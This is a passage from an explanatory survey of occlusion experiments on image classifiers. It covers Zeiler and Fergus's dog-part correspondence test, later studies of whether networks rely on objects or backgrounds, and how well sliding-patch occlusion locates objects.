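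Size alone does not explain the result. Removing a bed might do more damage because it takes up a large part of most bedroom photographs, but walls are large too and seldom survived. The order of removal may matter more, because the effect of removing an object depends on what is still in the picture. If two objects carry the same information, either can be removed early, and the other then becomes hard to remove. An object missing from the simplified image may therefore have contributed to the original classification. A single moving patch has the same problem, since covering one of the two objects leaves the other in view.

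## Does hiding the same part change the network in the same way across images?

Each map from the moving square describes one photograph, so a blue area over one dog's face does not show whether the network would treat another dog's face the same way. Many older recognition systems had an explicit mechanism for matching the parts of one object to those of another, such as a stored layout of the eyes and nose in a face. Convolutional networks have none, but Zeiler and Fergus thought that training might have produced an equivalent, and they looked for it by covering parts of images with patches.

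This test appears in the November 2013 version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper, and Zeiler kept a section on it in his thesis, dated January 2014. The conference version goes straight from the moving square to the classification results, and Zeiler and Fergus don't explain why they left the test out.

### Five dogs and a count of signs

They drew five pictures of dogs at random, all in frontal pose, and covered the same part of the face in each one. They did this for the right eye, the left eye and the nose and, as a comparison, for random parts of the dog. Let $x_i^l$ be the list of feature values in layer $l$ for picture $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the list for the same picture with the part covered. The effect of the patch is the difference

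$$\varepsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

If the network treats left eyes alike, covering the left eye should raise and lower much the same features in every dog. To measure this, Zeiler and Fergus kept only the sign of each difference and compared the signs for every pair of dogs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{\substack{i,j=1\\ i\neq j}}^{5} \mathcal{H}\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_i^l),\,\operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_j^l)\bigr)$$

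$\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ. Suppose a layer has only four features. For one dog they are (5, 2, 0, 3) before the patch and (1, 4, 0, 3) after it, so the differences are (4, −2, 0, 0) and the signs are (+, −, 0, 0). For another dog the signs are (+, +, 0, 0). The two lists of signs differ only in the second place, so the Hamming distance is 1, or 0.25 as a share of the four features. A lower score means a more consistent effect. The size of a change doesn't affect the score, so a feature that barely changes counts as much as the one that changes most.

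The formula does not quite match the published results. It sums Hamming distances over 20 ordered pairs (each of the ten pairs of dogs counts twice), so its result is a whole number. The table instead reports a "mean feature sign change", with all values below 0.11. Presumably Zeiler and Fergus divided by the number of pairs and the number of features. If they used the 9,216 pooled features of layer 5, a score of 0.067 means that two dogs differed in about 620 of them on average.

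| Layer | Random part | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

At layer 5 the eyes are clearly separate from the random parts, since the left eye's range ends at 0.076 and the random range starts at 0.090. The nose has a lower average than the random parts, but its range reaches 0.096 and overlaps theirs. At layer 7 none of the parts are clearly separate, because the averages differ by at most 0.005 and every spread is at least twice that. Zeiler and Fergus do not say whether the spreads are standard deviations or standard errors. The ten pairs also come from only five dogs, so they are not independent measurements.

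Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" at layer 5. They suggest that the scores are more alike at layer 7 because the upper layers serve to tell breeds apart.

### What else could lower the score

The paper does not break the score down, but it is easy to do. Suppose the patch changes a share $r$ of the features in each of two pictures, and a share $o$ of the features changes in both. Let $q$ be the fraction of these shared changes that go in opposite directions. A feature that changes in only one picture always counts as a disagreement, because its sign is zero in the other. The expected score is then

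$$D = 2(r-o) + q\,o$$

The score can therefore be low because the patch changes few features, changes the same features in both pictures, or changes them in the same direction. Correspondence between parts would produce the second and third effects, but the first and second can also have less interesting causes.

A difference in the number of changed features could by itself produce the difference in scores. Rectification leaves many features at zero, and a feature that is zero with and without the patch adds nothing to the score. If the changes fall on features at random and go up or down at random, with no correspondence between images, then $o=r^2$ and $q=\tfrac12$. An eye patch that changed 3.4% of the features would then score 0.066, and a random patch that changed 5.6% would score 0.107, almost exactly the published values. This explanation requires random patches to change more features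 than eye patches. The opposite is also possible, since a patch near the centre of the picture lies inside the windows of more units than one near the edge. Zeiler and Fergus report neither the size of the patches nor the number of features that changed, so we can't tell which patches changed more.

Position is the more serious problem. A layer 5 feature is one filter's response in one cell of a 6 by 6 grid, and patches in the same place affect the same cells. In frontal portraits the left eyes tend to be in roughly the same place, so covering them would tend to change the same features even if the network did not distinguish an eye from a cheek. The paper does not report whether the random patches were also in matching places across the five dogs. If they were not, the cells they affected would have overlapped less regardless of what the patches covered.

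If every patch changes 6% of the features and the directions are still random, the formula gives a score of 0.066 when 60% of the changed features are the same in two pictures, and 0.107 when only 15% are. The real overlap is unknown, and position alone may produce less than 60%, because different filters may be active in the same cell. But the layer 5 result does not require agreement about direction, the part of the measure that best fits the idea of a consistent effect.

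Position would also explain the results at layer 7. That layer is fully connected, so its features are not tied to places in the picture, and patches in different places no longer have to affect different features. The disadvantage of scattered random patches should therefore disappear, and the random score did fall from 0.107 to 0.073, while the eye scores hardly changed. If the upper layers had started to treat the eyes of different breeds differently, the eye scores might have risen instead, although scores from layers with different numbers of active features are not strictly comparable. In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus shifted five pictures up and down and found that small shifts changed the first layer's features dramatically and those of layer 7 much less, which also supports this explanation.

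A few more tests would have helped settle the matter. Covering the same coordinates in all five pictures, whatever part of the dog lay there, would have measured the effect of position alone. Comparing the left eye of one dog with the right eye of another would have tested whether the network treated them as different parts. Shifting some of the dogs sideways before covering their eyes would have separated the effect of hiding an eye from the effect of hiding its usual position. Five pictures are also very few. Using five hundred would have taken little computing time, though someone would have had to mark the eyes.

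### Matching parts without hiding them

A year later Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, asked the same question without patches. They cite the conference version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper, which lacks the dog test, and say its "heuristic visualizations" suggest a coarse ability to localize. Their network was almost identical to Krizhevsky's, and its training labels also contained no positions.

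In their main test, they took pictures of two objects of the same kind and looked for the distortion that would bring one into line with the other. Let $f_s(p)$ be the list of feature values at point $p$ of the source picture, $f_t$ the same for the target picture, and $w(p)$ the distance and direction in which point $p$ moves. They chose the movements that minimized

$$E(w) = \sum_p \bigl\|f_s(p)-f_t(p+w(p))\bigr\|_2 + \beta\sum_{(p,q)}\bigl\|w(p)-w(q)\bigr\|_2^2$$

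The first sum is small when matched points have similar features, and the second is small when neighbouring points move together. If the features of one cat's ear resemble those of another's, the distortion should map one ear onto the other. To check this, Long and colleagues used pictures with hand-marked keypoints such as eyes, noses and wheels. They transferred the marks from similar pictures and counted a transfer as correct if its distance from the true position was within 10% of the length of the object's longer side.

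Features from layer 4 got 24.9% of the keypoints right, and SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges, got 24.7%. Long and colleagues included a control that the dog test lacked. They copied the keypoints from the most similar pictures without any distortion. This relies only on similar pictures having similar layouts, and it got 19.9% right, four fifths of the network's score. For bottles, which mostly stand upright, copying got 48.1% right and the network's features got 50.6%. For dogs, copying got 12.7% and the network's features got 18.7%.

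Layout explains much of the apparent correspondence, but not all of it, and it explains less as the test becomes stricter. When a keypoint had to land within a distance of 2.5% of the object's longer side from its correct position, copying got 2.35% right and the network's features got 4.08%. Both scores are low, and even at the looser standard three keypoints in four were misplaced.

Long and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to name the part from the features at a keypoint. With layer 4 features it was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the best version of SIFT and 20% for layer 1. For the cat's left eye and nose, they also recorded where near the true point the classifier responded most. The responses clustered more tightly than the 16 pixels between neighbouring units, although each layer 4 unit has a window 131 pixels wide. These results are good evidence that information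 about parts is present at the right places, which is close to the second meaning of "localize". They do not show that the network uses this information to name the object, because Long and colleagues trained the part classifier themselves on labelled keypoints.

Their last test, which required finding the parts as well as naming them, again shows how much position can contribute. They trained a detector for each keypoint and combined its score with a location guess from the most similar training picture. Adding the guess raised SIFT's accuracy from 15.7% to 28.4%. Layer 5 features reached 42.5% with the same guess.

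### When the left eye is on the right

In most of these comparisons, matching parts by position gives the same answer as matching them by identity. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) separates the two by examining cases where they conflict. If a dog faces the camera in one picture and faces away in another, its left ear is on opposite sides of the two pictures, so matching by position pairs the left ear in one with the right ear in the other.

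Wang compared the features of a marked part in one picture with those of two marked parts in another, the correct one and its mirror counterpart. The model passed if the correct part was more similar. In 4,587 of the 28,978 comparisons, the wrong part was on the matching side of the object, and in 9,899 neither part matched better by side.

Much of a feature list describes what left and right eyes have in common. To isolate the rest, Wang also ran each picture's mirror image through the model and took half the difference between the two feature lists for the same point on the object, which cancels out whatever the lists share. The table compares the percentage of correct choices based on this difference with the percentage for a rule that picks the part with the more similar horizontal position within the object's box. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. DINOv2 is a newer kind of model,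 a transformer trained without labels, and MARCO adds layers to it trained specifically to match parts.

| Basis of the choice | All comparisons | Side favours neither part | Side favours the wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position only | 70.26 | 60.06 | 9.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.19 | 69.37 | 45.61 |
| DINOv2 | 70.66 | 70.25 | 17.68 |
| MARCO | 95.36 | 94.15 | 89.47 |

Overall, ResNet-50 and DINOv2 do little better than the position rule. They do clearly better than it when the side favours neither part, so their features contain more than position. But when the side favours the wrong part, ResNet-50 does slightly worse than chance and DINOv2 is usually wrong. Given the totals, ResNet-50 must be right about 85% of the time when the side favours the correct part.

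The five dogs are an easy test because they all face the camera, so the left eye always appears on the same side of the face. A consistent response to covering it could come from the eye or from the side it is on. Wang's result does not settle which explanation is right for the 2013 experiment, since Wang studied different models and compared features without covering anything. The result also concerns only the distinction between left and right, and a network may respond consistently to eyes even if it confuses one with the other.

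The side of the object seems to matter more than the object's place in the image. When Wang moved the whole object sideways, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for both DINOv2 and MARCO. Place in the image does have some influence in the related model DINOv3. *INSID3* (2026), by Cuttano and colleagues, shows that points at the same place in two pictures can have similar features even when their content has little in common. Wang reports that subtracting this positional component raised the share of correctly matched keypoints from 50.6% to 52.0%.

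MARCO's result depends heavily on whether the features are compared before or after its last stage. That stage uses a few trained layers to turn a coarse grid of features into a finer one. When Wang compared the coarse features directly, accuracy in the conflicting cases was 34.12%. When Wang compared the last stage's output, averaged back to the same coarse grid, accuracy was 88.84%. The last stage had no other input, so the information was already in the coarse features, but a direct comparison could not recover it. The same may be true of layer 7 in Zeiler and Fergus's network, where a comparison of signs showed no difference between eyes and random parts.

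## Does a fall in probability show that the network uses the object and not its surroundings?

When the grey square covered the Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell, so the output depended on something at that position. How much the context contributed is a separate question. Let $f(O,C)$ be the network's output when both the object and its context are visible, and let $\varnothing$ stand for whichever of the two the experimenter has hidden. Then

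$$\Delta_{\text{object}} = f(O,C)-f(\varnothing,C), \qquad \Delta_{\text{context}} = f(O,C)-f(O,\varnothing)$$

A patch over the object measures $\Delta_{\text{object}}$. No position of the patch measures $\Delta_{\text{context}}$, because the patch never hides the whole background at once.

### Forty background tiles and two dogs

Suppose a photograph consists of 41 equal tiles, one containing the object and 40 containing background. The object tile adds 4 to the class score and each background tile adds 0.1, so half of the total score of 8 comes from the background. Covering one tile at a time lowers the score by 4 at the object and by 0.1 everywhere else. The resulting map looks like that of a network that ignores the background, yet covering all 40 background tiles together would lower the score by 4, as much as covering the object.

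In this example a reader could recover the missing 4 by adding up the 40 small falls, but only because the score is a plain sum. If the network has one rival class with a fixed score of 5, the probability of the correct class starts at 0.953, and covering one background tile lowers it by less than 0.005. Forty such falls add up to 0.19, but covering all 40 tiles at once lowers the probability by 0.68. Nobody would notice a fall of 0.005 on a colour scale marked in steps of 0.1, like the one for the Pomeranian.

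Diffusion classifiers are a real example of something similar. They use an image generator to reconstruct the picture under each candidate label and choose the label with the smallest total error across all pixels. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that more of this error falls on the background than on the object, so a large background can dominate the choice. Zeiler and Fergus's network classifies differently, but its design also allows it to add up weak evidence from across a picture.

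An occlusion map can also make the object look unimportant. If either of two dogs in a photograph is enough for a probability of 0.9, both together give $1-0.1^2 = 0.99$. Covering one dog leaves 0.9, and covering both leaves 0. A patch that hides one dog at a time therefore produces two faint spots, although nothing else in the picture supports the label. When Bazzani and colleagues masked an eagle, its score hardly fell, but they could not determine why from the small fall alone.

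Backgrounds can also contain redundant evidence. If the score for "boat" rises by a fixed amount whenever any water is visible, covering one stretch of water has no effect while the rest remains in view. Adding up the falls from covering each stretch in turn would then give zero, however much the water contributed. Since water, grass and sky usually extend across much of a photograph, covering a small patch at a time is more likely to understate their contribution than that of a single compact object.

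A partial remedy is to test the network on a region alone as well as on the image without it. Pokkalla, Sekhri and colleagues (2017) did this with AlexNet (Krizhevsky's network) in *Class Correlation affects Single Object Localization using Pre-trained ConvNets*. For each candidate region, they made one image with the region blacked out, to test whether the network needs it, and another with only that region, enlarged to fill the frame, to test whether it is enough.

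The two tests together would expose both errors. Blacking out one of the two dogs leaves the probability at 0.9, but a crop of that dog also gives 0.9, so that dog is enough but not needed. In the tile example, the object alone scores 4 against the rival's 5 and has a probability of only 0.27, so the network needs the object but cannot recognize it from the object alone. Pokkalla and colleagues also found that the most influential regions tended to lie inside the object, on the parts that distinguish its class from similar ones. A network that needs the object may therefore need only part of it, such as the face.

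### What "just" commits the claim to

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to rule out the possibility that the network was "just using the surrounding context". Such a network would give the same output with the object hidden, so $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ would be zero. One clear fall when the object is covered is enough to reject that possibility for that photograph, provided the fall was caused by the loss of the object and not by the grey square itself. The tile example does not contradict this, because the network in it also uses more than context.

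On this reading, the 2013 conclusion requires only that the object matters, and the three maps are reasonable evidence that it did. Some readers also took the paper to show that context is unimportant, which this defence does not support. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) cite it to support the statement that most recognition algorithms look for patterns only in the foreground, then investigate how much a network can learn from the background.

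### Networks trained on objects or backgrounds alone

Zhu and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. They cropped each photograph to its boxes to make a set of objects, and painted the boxes black to make a set of backgrounds. They excluded a photograph from the background training set if the boxes covered more than half of it, which left 289,031 images, but they tested on the backgrounds of all 50,000 validation photographs. They trained a separate AlexNet on each set and tested every network on every kind of image. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top label, out of 1,000 classes, was correct.

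| Training images | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19 | 50.73 | 3.83 |
| Objects | 33.42 | 60.82 | 1.44 |
| Backgrounds | 4.26 | 1.69 | 14.41 |

The first row is the most relevant to the 2013 claim. An ordinary AlexNet lost 7.5 percentage points without the background and 54.4 without the object. This is evidence that such a network does not rely on context alone, and it is much better evidence than three photographs. The network's accuracy without the object was 3.83%, still 38 times better than guessing, so it made some use of the background even though nobody had trained it to.

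The size of that weight is harder to judge. The network trained on backgrounds did well enough on pictures with black boxes, but its accuracy fell to 4.26% on whole photographs, which still showed the same backgrounds. Evidently a network can fail on an unfamiliar kind of image even when the image contains everything it learned to use. The ordinary network had never seen large black boxes, so its 3.83% may understate how much it used backgrounds. The object crops are also imperfect, because they enlarge the object, which may help the network, and leave some background in the corners of the box.

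The 14.41% shows that backgrounds contain usable information, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network uses it. Some of the information may instead come from the black box, which reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, later measured how much the box reveals in a task with nine classes. A network trained only on objects against black was right about 23% of the time on backgrounds with the object's box blanked out, compared with 11% for guessing.

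People were much worse than the network at naming the class from the same backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues merged the thousand classes into 127 and gave volunteers 256 pictures. The volunteers named 18.36% of the backgrounds correctly, and the network 41.65%. The volunteers did better on objects, with 81.25% to the network's 75.32%. With 256 pictures, the human scores have a sampling error of about five points either way. The difference on backgrounds is much larger than this error, but the difference on objects is only just larger. So even when a person can't guess the label from a background, a network might.

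### Boats, water and a copyright tag

Torralba and Efros had worried about a boat classifier that responded to water, and Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported finding one in *Analyzing Classifiers*. They compared a deep convolutional network with an older method, Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes. The older method summarizes hand-designed local features from the whole photograph in one long list, which it passes to a simple classifier.

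To see what each system relied on, they computed attribution maps by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel $p$ has a relevance $R_p$. They then compared the average relevance outside the object's box with the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

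The Fisher vector system generally had the higher ratio. For boats, most of its relevance fell on the water below the hull, while the deep network's fell on the boat. The two systems had fairly similar average precisions on boats, 70.9 and 77.2, so this difference would have been hard to detect from test scores. For horses, the scores were nearly equal, but on one photograph the Fisher vector system's relevance lay almost entirely on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector system's relevance map changed completely, while the deep network's hardly changed.

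They concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The ratio $\mu$ doesn't justify that conclusion, because it compares averages per pixel, not totals. In the tile example, context supplies half the score, yet $\mu = 0.1/4 = 0.025$, which suggests that context hardly matters. Multiplying $\mu$ by the background's area and dividing by the object's gives the ratio of their total shares. For an object that fills a fifth of the picture, the shares are equal when $\mu = 0.25$.

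The comparison between the two systems is more convincing than the absolute claim, because both were tested on the same photographs with the same measure. But the difference could be due to training data rather than depth, since the deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, while the Fisher vector system learned only from PASCAL photographs. Bach and colleagues also left the backgrounds unchanged except for removing the copyright tag, so their conclusion about context is only as reliable as the relevance maps.

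### Keeping the object and changing the background

Xiao and colleagues changed the backgrounds directly. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut the objects out along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which might themselves cause errors. To control for this, they compared the accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same category with the accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random category. They call the difference the background gap.

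The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks from their study. In the images used for the last column, strips of background also fill the object's place. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Network and training | Original photograph | Background of the same class | Background of a random class | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0, 1,000 classes | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
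| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

Moving the object to another background of the right class lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes by 13.9 points. Changing that background to one of a random class lowered it by only 6.0 more. Without the same-class control, a reader could easily have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to misleading backgrounds. Across all the networks, the difference in accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on 1,000 classes and 13 to 22 after training on nine.

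Hiding the object can't settle how much context contributes. With the object removed, EfficientNet-b0 did hardly better than chance, but with the object visible, a background from a random class lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points. The first result alone would suggest too small a role for the background. Background evidence too weak to identify an object by itself may still decide between two labels when the object fits both almost equally well.

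The smaller gap after training on 1,000 classes fits the idea that many classes provide counterexamples. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same photographs with either 9 or 144 labels. The finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3 points, so most of the improvement must have another cause, which they did not find.

Two of their more striking figures tend to be read too broadly. For 87.5% of the objects, some background made the network name the background's class, but they found these backgrounds by searching a large collection for the worst one. The figure measures how easily an adversary could fool the network, not what happens in an ordinary photograph. They also report that a network needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it was right on the whole photograph and wrong when the object had a random background. That network had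 trained on only about 45,000 photographs. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% with backgrounds of the right class, and to 53.6% with random backgrounds. Over a third of the loss thus occurred when the background still matched the correct answer.

More accurate networks were better at identifying the class from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can therefore use context well without depending on it heavily. Xiao and colleagues made a network nearly insensitive to backgrounds by training it on objects with random ones, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training.

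### Background reliance in 2025 and 2026

The networks in those experiments are now old, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar background test to 326 ImageNet models. It reports a score called object focus, which is lower the more accuracy a model loses when backgrounds come from other classes. The averages for different groups of models ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. Recent convolutional networks averaged 0.92 and transformers of similar size 0.93. The model ranked best overall, the transformer EVA02-B/14, scored 0.97. The ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes in the 2020 table kept 93% of its accuracy (76.3/82.3). If that percentage is comparable to object focus, the typical model has changed little, although the best have improved.

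A score of 0.97 does not mean that the model ignored the background in 97% of its decisions. A wrong background could lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the predicted label, and the score would not reflect the drop.

An average over many classes can also hide large differences between them. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the one-to-one pairing of objects with backgrounds that lowered accuracy most, and the other half to test that pairing on new photographs. Li kept only the 14 test classifiers whose number of correct answers hardly changed when each object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% over random pairings, 43.7% on the hardest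 and 57.7% on the easiest. Every pairing used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 14-point difference between the hardest and easiest comes from which objects were pasted onto which backgrounds.

The next table shows how much the effect depends on the object. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same object on a plain grey background, averaged over the 20 classifiers used to choose the pairing.

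| Object | Least harmful background | Most harmful background |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Clouds, −4.2 | Building, −51.3 |
| Cat | Concrete wall, −2.0 | Grass, −23.9 |
| Truck | Sky, −0.5 | Sea, −21.4 |
| Dog | Snow or sea, +0.4 | Building, −2.1 |

The labelled object is a dog in two of the three photographs in the published 2013 figure, and backgrounds mattered least for dogs in Li's test. If the older network behaved similarly, three photographs of airplanes might have given a different impression. Part of the result for dogs may come from the scoring, because Li added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to a label, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

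A common background can still lower a network's accuracy. Buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in the collection that Li used, yet they were the worst background for airplanes. They may have been distracting or made the airplane's outline hard to pick out. A network can lose accuracy on a cluttered background without having learned to treat the usual background as evidence, so these falls measure how sensitive the network is to context more than how much it relies on context to identify the object.

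Context can help or hurt the same model, depending on whether the object is visible. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Removing the background improved their performance, probably because it removed distracting objects, and blurring the background improved it most. When a silhouette replaced the object, the models did better with the background than without it. $\Delta_{\text{context}}$ can therefore be negative, and an average near zero may combine photographs in which the background helped with others in which it hurt.

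A network's confidence can depend on the type of scene even when the object is unchanged. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) placed birds on land and water backgrounds in 23,176 composites, keeping each bird's position and size fixed, and tested two versions of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP. Switching between land and water changed the predicted class's lead 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as switching between two scenes of the same type. Switching within a type also changed the lead, so only part of the effect came from the difference between land and water. Artefacts of pasting may account for some of the rest.

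*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) contains the closest recent counterpart to the grey-square experiment. Its tests erase every labelled copy of an object from a photograph, which avoids the two-dog problem, and fill the gap with generated background. A model that still answers that the object is there scores higher on context reliance. The mean score across 30 vision-language models was 0.274, or 0.228 without the pictures in which traces such as a shadow might have revealed the object. In two of the models, erasing the object moved the log-odds of the answer (the logarithm of the ratio of "yes" to "no") by 2.8 to 3.8, while erasing background regions of the same size moved them by 0.32 to 0.41. A patch map of such a model would show a strong fall at the object and little elsewhere, as in 2013, even if the model sometimes reported the object from context after it was erased.

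## How accurately does a sliding patch locate an object?

Zeiler and Fergus did not turn their occlusion maps into boxes that could be compared with the objects' true positions. Computer vision has a standard way to score such boxes, and other researchers have since produced them by hiding parts of photographs.

### From a map to a scored box

To draw a box from an attribution map, a program usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, keeps the cells above a threshold, and puts the tightest possible box around the largest connected group. It then compares this box, $A$, with the box that a person drew around the object, $B$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

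$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This ratio is the intersection over union. By the usual rule, the predicted box is correct if the ratio is at least 0.5.

Suppose the true box around a dog is 120 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 12,000 pixels, and a predicted box of the same size lies 30 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share $90\times100=9{,}000$ pixels and together cover $24{,}000-9{,}000=15{,}000$, so the ratio is 0.6 and the prediction counts as correct. If the box were 40 pixels too far to the right, the ratio would be exactly 0.5. If the predicted box instead fits the dog's face perfectly and measures 60 by 50 pixels, all of its 3,000 pixels lie on the dog, but the ratio is only $3{,}000/12{,}000=0.25$ and the prediction counts as wrong. A box inside the true box has to fill at least half of it to count as correct.

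An occlusion map like the one for the Pomeranian, where the probability fell most when the patch covered the face, could therefore correctly show what the output depends on and still produce a wrong bounding box.

Some scores also require the right label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) drew boxes from maps that combine a network's last feature maps, weighted by the gradient of the class score. The network's top label was right for 69.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and both the label and its box were right for 43.5%, so the box was right for about 62% of the correctly labeled photographs. With boxes from Simonyan's gradient saliency maps, the same network got both right for 38.9% of the validation photographs. To measure position alone, researchers give the program the correct label and score the box for that class.

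### Growing a box from falls in the output

In *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks*, Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues (2014) turned occlusion into a full localization method. They used a network with Krizhevsky's architecture, trained on ImageNet labels without bounding boxes. They filled the hidden regions with the average colour of the training images, which reaches the first layer as zeros.

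If $h(x,b)$ is photograph $x$ with rectangle $b$ hidden, and $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$, the drop is

$$d_c(x,b)=\max\bigl(f_c(x)-f_c(h(x,b)),\,0\bigr)$$

The maximum discards cases in which hiding part of the image raises the output. To avoid using the correct label, Bazzani and colleagues summed the drops for the network's top five guesses, which include the right class 82% of the time. The results were almost the same as with the correct label.

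They used an existing segmentation program to divide the photograph into small regions and hid the rectangle around each one, rather than sliding a patch. (Hiding only the region left its outline visible, and the network could still use the shape.) They then merged the two most similar regions, measured the drop for the new one, and repeated this until a single region covered the whole photograph. Every region formed along the way supplied a candidate box.

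The similarity of two regions is the average of four terms. Two of them favour merging regions that are small and close together, and another compares appearance, using the network's own features. The last term compares the drops $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$s_{\text{drop}}=1-|d_i-d_j|\cdot\max(1-d_i,\,1-d_j)$$

Two regions with drops of 0.9 and 0.7 get a score of $1-0.2\times0.3=0.94$, while two with drops of 0.3 and 0.1 get $1-0.2\times0.9=0.82$. The same difference of 0.2 lowers the score less when both regions are important, which helps a dog's face merge with its chest even if the face matters more. Regions with equal drops get the full score of 1 even when both drops are zero, so stretches of irrelevant sky merge as well. Without this term, precision fell by 8% and recall by 10%.

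Finally, Bazzani and colleagues ranked the candidate boxes by how much hiding each one lowered the network's output, and removed near-duplicates. When a photograph contained several similar objects, the top box often enclosed them all, because hiding all of them caused the largest drop.

### What the sliding patch scored

The main test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and measured recall, the share of true boxes that the method found. With one guess per photograph, recall was 23.4% higher than for the best rival, BING, a fast program that proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind. The advantage lasted for the first ten guesses, but other methods found more objects with more guesses.

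The 23.4% is a relative gain over BING, but another result sets a minimum for each method's recall. Bazzani and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which classifies the contents of each rectangle on its own, and its recall was 46 percentage points lower than their method's. Recall can't be negative, so their method must have found at least 46% of the objects, and BING at least $46/1.234\approx37\%$.

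The other baseline was a sliding occlusion box, which they describe as reminiscent of Zeiler and Fergus's approach. They moved boxes of several sizes over a fixed grid and ranked the positions by the drop. The box's recall was 18 points below their method's. BING would have trailed by that much only if their method had found about 95% of the objects. That is hardly possible with one guess per photograph, since the 50,000 photographs contain 76,750 marked objects. The plain occlusion box must therefore have done worse than BING, which uses no information about the class and takes 0.2 seconds per photograph.

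The grid of boxes still beat the sliding window by 28 points, so the falls in output did carry useful information about position. But the grid lacked a good way to find the object's edges. The full method finds them largely through its initial segmentation and merging, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure what the classifier itself had learned about location. Bazzani and colleagues also give few details of the baseline, and a better choice of box sizes might have narrowed the gap.

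They then tested whether their boxes could replace hand-drawn ones in training detectors, programs that find and label objects in a picture. They trained detectors for 200 classes on 50 photographs per class, using each photograph's three best boxes as examples of the object. The table gives the mean average precision, which scores each class's ranked detections under the 50% overlap rule and averages the scores over all classes. In every row, a program called Selective Search supplied the background examples and the candidate boxes for the test.

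| Source of the training boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Selective Search | 18.31 |
| BING | 19.55 |
| Bazzani and colleagues | 20.43 |
| People | 25.40 |

Bazzani and colleagues' result is about 20% lower than that of training on hand-drawn boxes, though they call it remarkably close. BING's boxes did nearly as well. Replacing them with Bazzani and colleagues' boxes closed only 0.88 points of the 5.85-point gap to hand-drawn boxes, or 15%. When their method also supplied the background and test boxes, the score was 19.60.

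Their failures bear directly on the 2013 claim, because the networks were so similar. Hiding one of two golden retrievers hardly changed the output. Hiding the bald eagle mentioned earlier also made little difference, which they attribute to background colours that the network had learned to associate with eagles. In a third photograph, the network still recognized a basketball after they hid it, probably because basketballs so often appear with players. They chose these photographs to illustrate failures and don't say how common such cases are. The method could still propose a good box in some of these cases, because the other three similarity terms don't depend on the drop in output.

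### A face instead of a dog

In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018) argue that hiding parts of test photographs can find only the most discriminative part of an object. They give the methods of Zeiler and Fergus and of Bazzani and colleagues as examples. During training, a network needs only enough evidence to pick the right label, so if a dog's face is enough, nothing rewards the network for also using the legs and tail. Singh and colleagues write that hiding patches at test time is too late to change this.

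Similar classes make the problem worse, because a tail that raises the scores of all dog breeds equally doesn't help the network distinguish a Pomeranian from a keeshond. When Pokkalla and colleagues searched for the region that most influenced AlexNet, its overlap with the true box began to fall after the third step, as the region shrank onto one part of the object. They attribute this to the many similar classes in the training data and expect a network trained on more distinct classes to respond to whole objects, but they did not train one.

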